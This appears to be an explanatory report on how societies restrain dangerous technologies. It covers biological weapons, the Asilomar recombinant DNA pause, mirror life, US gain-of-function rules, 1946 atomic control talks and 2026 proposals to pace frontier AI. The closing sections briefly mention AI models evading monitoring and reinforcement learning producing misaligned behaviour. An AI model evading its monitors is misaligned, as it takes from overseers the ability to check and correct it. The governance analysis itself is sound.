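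The National Security Council met on 18 November 1969 for less than two hours. The minutes, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014), show that General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked to keep the stockpile. He said that agents and delivery systems cost only $7 million a year, and that the plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days but would take two to three years to reopen if it closed. He added that nobody could verify what the Soviet Union had. But Wheeler also said that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, said that biological weapons had no deterrent quality.

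In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) renounced both lethal and incapacitating biological weapons, warning that their use could have uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. Issues in Science and Technology calls the warning about epidemics a red herring, because none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. Meselson had been less confident that they wouldn't spread, since germs released in such an unnatural way might become more contagious.

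Nixon gave up biological weapons without requiring the Soviet Union to do anything first. He hoped that other nations would follow, but the decision made sense even if they did not, because the United States could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. By contrast, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had wanted a Soviet pledge in return for giving up the hydrogen bomb, which many people thought could decide a war.

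Nixon's treatment of chemical weapons is a useful comparison, because the same people considered chemical and biological weapons at the same meeting. He called the use of chemical weapons "repugnant to the conscience of mankind", but he renounced only their first use. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* from his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, kept a chemical arsenal for deterrence and retaliation. The generals thought they might need chemical weapons on a European battlefield, which suggests that military value mattered more than moral disgust. Nixon does not seem to have been especially proud of his decision on biological weapons. In 1970 he grumbled to Kissinger that people had praised him for the wrong things, including that decision.

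The renunciation has lasted. In February 1970 Nixon extended it to toxins, the poisons that living things make, and by 1973 the army had destroyed its stockpile. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that someone at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin against orders. But no good evidence has emerged that the United States resumed making biological weapons, even when it discovered that the Soviet Union had greatly expanded its own programme after Nixon's announcement.

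### The halt in genetic engineering

In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and colleagues showed that they could splice a gene from another organism into a bacterium, which then copied it. The combined genetic material is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He had already postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

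In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who gave up some of the most exciting uses of their own invention just as competitors were learning it. The signatories had no evidence that anyone had been harmed. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

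In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow a halt on some recombinant DNA experiments. The evening before the vote, lawyers explained that scientists and their universities could be sued if someone got hurt, which many in the audience had not considered. The participants agreed to end the halt for most experiments. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the published statement, proposed matching precautions to the estimated risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The statement proposed continuing the halt for a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

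The NIH turned these proposals into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, and even some of them failed to comply. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that it had cloned the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. It destroyed the clones and repeated the work.

The strict rules lasted only a few years. In 1979 researchers reported putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. Other studies suggested the standard laboratory strain was too weak to survive long in the human gut. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines that year, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Watson, another of the eleven, had long since decided the alarm was a mistake.

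Commercial pressure grew over the same period. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and its scientists made human insulin in bacteria two years later. The effects of this pressure and of the new evidence are hard to separate, because both favoured looser rules. But the evidence was good, and no known epidemic has come from the experiments that the NIH released from its rules. That makes Asilomar a reasonable model of a pause that ends when tests come back reassuring. Nobody knows whether the scientists would have kept to the rules if the tests had gone badly while commercial pressure was growing.

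#### Who set the agenda?

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy" in private, since they alone had imposed the halt and lifted it. Later critics, such as the historian Susan Wright, argued that by defining the problem as containment, biologists had made themselves the only people qualified to solve it. The biologists also had an interest in showing Congress that it need not legislate. Even *Reconsidering Asilomar*, Russo's retrospective in a magazine for scientists, describes the participants as an elite group. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in regulation but says its broader implications remain controversial.

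The Asilomar meeting succeeded partly because its agenda was narrow. In four days, 150 people could agree on laboratory procedures, but probably not on the future of human heredity. Leaving out weapons was still a serious omission, because the Soviet military was starting to use the same methods on pathogens and nothing agreed at Asilomar applied to that work.

The biologists' fear that outsiders would ban the work outright was exaggerated. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, to review them. After several months of hearings, the board largely agreed with the scientists and recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. The council accepted the recommendation.

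### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror organism would reverse every such molecule. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

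In December 2024, 38 scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria, in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that some of them had long hoped to create such bacteria and that most had at first doubted there was much danger. Kate Adamala, the first author, had worked towards a mirror cell with a federal grant and chose not to continue.

Adamala and colleagues worried mainly that people, animals and plants might all fail to fight off a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal ones, because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microscopic predators might be unable to eat them. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a substantial fraction of plant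 and animal species, including people. They did not trust containment, because laboratories have accidents and anyone who had a safely disabled mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards fairly easily.

The benefits looked small by comparison. Mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore wanted governments to ban research aimed at creating mirror life and funders not to fund it. They also wanted to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They asked for no new limits on other research into mirror molecules or on most work with synthetic cells.

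Going public was also risky, because a warning can give someone the idea. The group judged that it had time, since its members thought the capability was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates 10 to 30 years. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, and quotes the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the 38, as unsure how many of the steps will prove hard.

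#### Where to draw the line

The group arranged meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore to test its conclusions. Participants at the fiftieth-anniversary Asilomar meeting in February 2025 also discussed mirror life. That year, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Magazines soon brought the subject to a wider public, as CNRS Le journal did in France with *Alerte à la biologie miroir*.

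John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that pretty much everyone agreed creating mirror life was "a very, very bad idea". Glass is one of the 38, so he is not an independent judge of the consensus, but few scientists have defended making a mirror organism. Scientists disagree much more about the steps towards one. Ireland (2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*) reports that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might expect.

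The ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, is the hardest case. A mirror ribosome could make mirror drugs far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also bring a mirror cell closer. Ting Zhu's laboratory at Westlake University in China has worked towards a mirror ribosome for years. A ban would deprive some researchers of a valuable tool, whereas they lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria. But Adamala and colleagues want anyone trying to build a mirror cell to face several difficult and expensive steps, and allowing mirror ribosomes is hard to reconcile with that.

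Some scientists think even the general alarm is premature. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared a ban to outlawing the transistor for fear that it would lead to cybercrime thirty years later. The comparison is a fair warning about how little anyone can foresee that far ahead. But transistors don't reproduce, and the group's proposal would still allow most of the research that his comparison implies it would ban.

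There are also scientific reasons to doubt that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. They would struggle to use much of the food in nature, which has the wrong handedness for them, and the evidence that they would escape immune systems comes from experiments on mirror molecules rather than whole organisms. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge the first problem but reply that there is enough food without any handedness for common bacteria to grow. Nobody can settle the question directly without creating mirror bacteria. The scientists of the 1970s could test weakened bacteria in mice and relax the rules step by step. With mirror life, researchers can safely test only the parts, for instance by studying how immune cells respond to mirror proteins, so the uncertainty will probably last longer.

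Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, argues that existing oversight based on lists of organisms and genetic sequences works badly for synthetic cells, and that regulators should look at what a system can do. A mirror bacterium would be an extreme example, because it could be very dangerous without being related to any pathogen on a list.

### Conditions for restraint

Four conditions seem to make restraint easier: the capability has little military or commercial value, few groups can build it, they act early, and the experts agree.

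| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Mirror life, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who called for restraint | A president | Eleven scientists | 38 scientists |
| Value of what they gave up | Low for a nuclear power | High for science, with profits still to come | Low for the organism, higher for some steps towards it |
| Who could build it | Almost any industrial state | A small number of laboratories | Nobody yet |
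| When they acted | After more than 25 years of work | About a year after the key experiments | At least a decade ahead |
| Agreement among experts | Strong, apart from the Joint Chiefs | Strong on a pause, weaker on the rules | Strong on the organism, weaker on the steps |
| How long it has lasted | Since 1969 | Months for the halt, a few years for strict rules | Too soon to say |

The United States renounced biological weapons late, and many states could have built them, but the renunciation has lasted more than half a century. The halt in genetic engineering came early and had wide support, but within months rules replaced it, and the NIH soon relaxed them. Three cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but the low value of a capability seems to matter most for lasting restraint. Early action and wide agreement may be enough for a pause.

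How much a weapon is worth is partly a matter of opinion. The Soviet Union, like the United States, had thousands of nuclear weapons, but its leaders still valued biological weapons highly, and powerful officials and scientists gained from the programme. The American programme was small, and the generals cared more about keeping their chemical weapons. Whether a government gives up a weapon may depend less on how much it would lose than on whether the people who would lose by the decision can block it.

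Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. It has enormous commercial and military value, and several companies can build it. Experts increasingly agree that it could be dangerous, but they disagree about how dangerous it is and what to stop.

#### How common is restraint?

Three cases cannot show how often builders hold back, but some researchers have collected more. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), listed technologies that people have slowed or avoided despite apparent reasons to pursue them, including human cloning, geoengineering and genetic changes to human embryos. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas made a similar argument that year in *Paths Untaken*. These collections are good evidence that people don't always build whatever they can, but weaker evidence that people resist strong temptations, since Grace allows that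 some of the weapons on her list may not have been useful.

Her list includes resisted technologies whether or not resisting them was a good decision. In one case, caution probably led to more deaths. American rules held back trials of strep A vaccines for decades, although the bacterium kills around half a million people a year.

Any list of cases of restraint will miss some, because people easily forget a technology that nobody finished. Few people have heard of Project Pluto, an American nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radioactive material along its route. Engineers tested its reactor successfully, but the government cancelled it in 1964, partly because ballistic missiles could do the job and partly because officials thought it too provocative. This bias makes restraint look rarer than it is. But people looking for restraint can also overcount it by including projects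 that failed for technical reasons or that someone will revive later. In 2018, for example, Russia announced that it was developing its own nuclear-powered cruise missile.

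## How has research on dangerous viruses been regulated?

The NIH relaxed its early rules on genetic engineering because tests were reassuring. But the United States has stopped and restarted research on dangerous viruses several times, usually because of an accident, a pandemic or a new president, and seldom because anyone had measured the risk better. The sequence began with the bird flu viruses that Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka made contagious between ferrets. The NIH had helped fund both projects without specially reviewing their dangers.

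### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 the government showed the two unpublished papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises on research others could misuse. In December the board advised Science and Nature to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and mutations that would let someone repeat the work. The board could not enforce its advice, but the journals held the papers back while the argument went on. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days so that governments could discuss them, but the pause lasted a year.

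The board reversed its advice in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both men had revised their papers, and Fouchier now made clear that his virus had not killed ferrets that caught it through the air. Officials had also found no practical way to give the missing details only to scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

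Withholding the details would probably not have gained much time, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. The more useful question was whether to fund such experiments at all, and officials took it up only after the viruses existed. In March 2012 they told federal agencies to look for risky projects among the research the agencies funded on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, two more policies followed in February 2013, a month after the researchers ended their own pause. From then on, the health department had to review certain bird flu experiments before the NIH could fund them.

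### The funding pause of 2014

The next pause in research came in 2014, after the CDC's accidents with anthrax and bird flu and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October, the White House suspended new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

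The NIH eventually counted 21 projects affected by the pause and exempted ten of them. Some of the exempted researchers were adapting the MERS virus, which does not normally make mice ill, so that they could test drugs in mice. Experiments on mice infected with an adapted strain, published in 2020, helped show that remdesivir worked against MERS. The drug soon became a treatment for COVID-19. Microbiologists fear losing research like this. But the exemptions show that a pause can spare useful work if somebody examines the projects one by one.

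The pause lasted three years. Gryphon Scientific's assessment did not estimate the absolute risk, so officials still did not know how dangerous the research was when they ended the pause in December 2017.

### A review that few projects reached

The health department's new framework required a committee of officials to review any project likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The term covered pathogens that someone had made more transmissible or more virulent, and that were both highly virulent and able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people. The framework exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The committee approved bird flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, but the public learned of this only when Science reported it in February 2019. The department did not name the committee's members or publish its reasoning.

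By early 2023 the committee had reviewed only three projects. This may be partly because few laboratories do such work. But the committee could review a project only if the agency that wanted to fund it referred it, so the funder decided whether its own project needed outside scrutiny.

The NIH had already made a similar judgement during the pause. In 2016 its staff asked EcoHealth Alliance whether the bat coronavirus experiments it was funding in Wuhan fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they did not, and the NIH agreed, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. The health department suspended EcoHealth's funding in 2024 and barred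 it from federal money for five years in January 2025. The viruses in these experiments were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it, but the dispute shows how much the NIH relied on a grantee to interpret the rules and report its own results.

An experiment at Boston University exposed two more gaps in 2022. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original COVID-19 virus. The combined virus killed eight of ten mice, whereas Omicron killed none and the original virus killed all of them. Whether the researchers had made a virus more dangerous therefore depended on which of the two it was compared with. The university's own biosafety committee had approved the work, and the university said it did not need federal clearance because it had paid for the experiments itself.

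### The rules of 2024 and the order of 2025

COVID-19 also undermined the 2017 definition, because the virus caused a global disaster while killing a small share of the people it infected. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the biosecurity board wanted to extend reviews to pathogens without a high fatality rate. The White House published new rules in May 2024. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes them to the pandemic and to concern about American-funded work in Wuhan. The new rules covered more experiments than the old ones, but fewer than officials had proposed in 2023.

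Marc Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter rules for over a decade, gave the policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects. Other supporters called it the clearest set of rules in the world for such research (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health), but wanted Congress to extend it to work that receives no federal money.

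Universities spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Two days later the NIH withdrew its instructions for applying it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research*, the administration objected that earlier rules relied on researchers to report themselves and lacked enforcement. The history of the 2017 framework partly supports this complaint, but nobody got to test whether the 2024 policy would have worked better.

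In June 2025 the NIH told grantees to search their own work for dangerous gain-of-function research. It said it would end support for such research in certain foreign countries and suspend the rest. It suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in Science. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so few experts expect it to cause an explosive pandemic. Some of the other projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

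In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology protested on behalf of 40 organisations that the NIH had stopped experiments that had been standard in tuberculosis research for more than 40 years, and that agency staff disagreed about what the order covered (ASM, 2025). Three projects were sent for review in about five years under the narrow 2017 definition, while 40 were stopped within months under the broad 2025 one. Neither number is good evidence of how many projects were dangerous.

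### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the president's deadline. It drops the earlier lists of pathogens. Instead, the United States Government refuses to fund research on any harmful biological agent that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of these outcomes:

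1. Making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms.
2. Weakening a beneficial immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine.
3. Making it resist useful drugs or preventive treatments, or helping it to evade detection.
4. Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse.
5. Changing which hosts or tissues it can infect.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.
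7. Creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent, such as the 1918 influenza virus.

It must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". A surge in hospital patients that impairs the health system would count. The loss of trade in an important crop or the spread of dangerous information could also count.

This second condition is important because ordinary research often produces one of the seven outcomes. Adapting MERS to mice, for example, changes the virus's host range. Whether the government may fund that work depends on whether the adapted virus could seriously harm society, and the policy does not state how probable that harm has to be.

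The policy also has a middle category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which the government may fund after a review. Research falls into this category if experts think one of the listed outcomes has a "non-trivial likelihood", whereas the ban applies if the risk is "substantial". The policy doesn't quantify either term. According to a footnote, researchers should weigh the benefit of developing medical countermeasures against the possible harm, but the introduction rules out dangerous research "in any circumstance". A virologist could reasonably read the ban as absolute, or as applying only when the benefits are too small.

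#### Research abroad

The rules for foreign work are much broader. Federal agencies may not fund any life-science research in a country of concern, such as China, or by a listed person or institution in any other foreign country, even if no pathogen is involved. In other countries with inadequate oversight, agencies may fund research that could threaten health or security only after assessing the threat and the institution's ability to manage it. These rules could prevent another dispute like the one over Wuhan, but they also give American funders less chance to see what laboratories in these countries are doing.

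#### Who checks, and what happens to those who break the rules

The scientist applying for the grant still makes the first judgement and must certify it in writing. An official at the institution also certifies the application. If the work is borderline, the institution's review panel helps the scientist assess the risks and benefits and write a plan for keeping the experiment out of the prohibited category. A single independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days, though officials can ask for an answer within 30 days in an emergency or for national security.

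NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that funders could no longer judge their own work. This is largely true of borderline projects that reach the independent body, whose members' names will be public. But the funding agency still makes the final funding decision, and a project that everyone involved considers harmless may never reach the body. The body's main safeguard against this is its power to audit up to a quarter of the certificates in which scientists declare that their work is not dangerous.

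A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such a result, both scientist and institution can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Contracts must also state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim. Universities therefore have a strong reason to report doubtful cases, but also to discourage scientists from proposing such experiments.

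#### AI and private money

A federally funded laboratory may use AI to design a dangerous virus on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It must apply the policy once it proposes to make the virus. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but the group has no stated power to stop anything.

A rule that covers only physical work is easier to enforce, since inspectors can find a virus more readily than a computer file containing its design. But somebody without federal money could use that design. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that Altman, Amodei and others had asked lawmakers in June for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. In November the NIH told its grantees to start buying synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a new national screening policy by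 July 2027 (Harvard Medical School's *Immediate* lists the deadlines). The instruction does not apply to other buyers.

The policy has the same gap for privately funded research. A university that takes federal life-science money must look for dangerous work funded by others and report it every year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop that work. If Boston University repeated its experiment with its own money, the government would probably hear about it, though perhaps not in advance. A company without federal money doesn't have to report such work, although ignoring the policy could count against it in a later application for a grant or contract. The White House concedes that a complete ban would require legislation.

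### Too strict or too loose?

In July 2026 ASM (2026) warned that the policy's definitions were broad, that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research was ambiguous, and that the resulting ban would probably weaken preparation for outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that ASM's strategy chief, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop someone from misusing a published method. The policy also explicitly allows the development of vaccines and drugs. ASM's warning is most persuasive about research that comes before a vaccine or drug, such as the MERS work in mice, because the benefits of such research are hard to prove in an application.

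Supporters of tighter rules were not satisfied either. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy could be applied in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage anything to do with infectious diseases. She also pointed out that researchers often do experiments because they cannot predict the results. This unpredictability is a serious problem for a rule that punishes failure to recognise an unexpected result, but it is also the best reason to review experiments in advance.

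The tuberculosis suspensions support the charge that officials are stopping too much research. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said in HHS's announcement that the policy replaced "weak oversight" with clear safeguards, but the safeguards were slow to arrive. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency had written its own rules, which were due within 120 days, although the policy itself gives both 120 and 180 days for such guidance. In late November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers that the projects were on hold. By then, some tuberculosis work had been stopped for well over a year without the review that might have cleared it.

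The NIH has also proposed replacing the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar. The replacement, described in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), would extend coverage to all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk research. This could improve everyday safety more than the ban, since most laboratory accidents happen in work that is not gain-of-function research.

### Does every country stop and restart?

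Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that the American approach had been evolving as new threats emerged. That is a fair defence of changing the rules after COVID-19, but it does not explain why the government discarded a new policy just before it was due to take effect. The United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. Apart from the licensing of listed pathogens, its rules are mostly conditions on grants, which a president can rewrite without Congress. In 2025 a Senate committee approved the *Risky Research Review Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would create a permanent board to review federal funding for high-risk research. The next president would find it harder to abolish a board created by law, but the board would still have no authority over privately funded research.

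Canada regulates this research by statute, through the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act of 2009. Since December 2015, anyone who works with all but the least dangerous human pathogens has needed a licence, whoever funds the work. Canada has had no equivalent of the American funding pauses. When the ferret experiments caused alarm in early 2012, its public health agency said that laboratories should handle the new bird flu viruses only at the highest level of containment, but it did not stop the work. Stopping and restarting research is therefore not inevitable, although Canada also had far fewer such projects to argue about.

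Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) report in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* that many other countries still lack awareness and governance structures. Even a stable licensing system does not guarantee good decisions, as Canada's approval of the horsepox project suggests.

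## Can rival AI developers agree to slow down?

The US government enforces its rules on virus research mainly through the grants it gives. Frontier AI companies don't need such grants, and their rivals answer to other governments, so slowing down would require an agreement among competitors and eventually among states. Governments tried to negotiate a similar agreement on atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

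### The atomic plan of 1946

In March 1946 the US State Department released the Acheson–Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board of consultants that wrote it. Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which every country promises not to make bombs and inspectors check. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and material for weapons, so inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with a plant it was allowed to own. The consultants also doubted that able scientists would want a job that was only police work.

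The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine. Inspectors would no longer have to guess at intentions, because any government that mined uranium for itself would be breaking the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so if a government seized the ones on its soil, the others would be alerted and would have plants on their own territory.

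President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch kept the authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning and destroying all atomic weapons before discussing controls. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have no veto, so a majority made up largely of American allies could vote to punish it. The authority would also own mines and plants on Soviet territory. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its bombs and the Soviet Union would have lost time building its own. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet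 Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council, and it went no further.

Acheson thought the veto clause did harm for no gain. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule would not settle that. A plan without the clause might have kept the talks alive longer. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) portrays him as determined to have one. Even the original report would have let foreigners own and inspect plants in a closed police state. Any version would probably have failed, though the Americans did little to test this. They kept making bombs during the talks and exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July 1946.

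### The proposals of 2026

The AI companies' employees began by asking for the means to slow down. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists among the signatories Dario Amodei, Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

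Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the statement's signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of slowing down later, with a third party to support it. The statement was easy to sign because it does not ask any company to slow down now. Axios reported that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

Amodei's essay of 12 September went further and set out three steps:

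1. Embedded evaluators. Each company gives outside experts, such as those at METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. Democratic coordination. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
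3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever others did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised evaluators similar access to OpenAI, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but none of the three had yet said how fast development should go.

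On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls building smarter AI imperative, but makes these limits a condition for continuing. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

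### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads text as tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on each prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, while a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

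In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argued that better prediction underlies most of the progress in AI, and published OpenAI's scores even though this helps its competitors. He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test, but does not know what they will be, and he expects today's ways of auditing models to work less well. He therefore proposed shared limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", that developers would not cross until they had, for example, a method to replace reading a model's chain of thought.

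A limit of this kind would have to come quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take models eleven months at the older rate but about seven weeks at the newer one, which is very little time to invent a new way of monitoring them.

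Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three problems with using perplexity. The first is that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text, and misses reinforcement learning, the later stage when the model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

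His second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Past results support the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more useful. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of that progress. But Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had asked for other measurements too, and Kaplan would keep loss as one of several, alongside a finished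 model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

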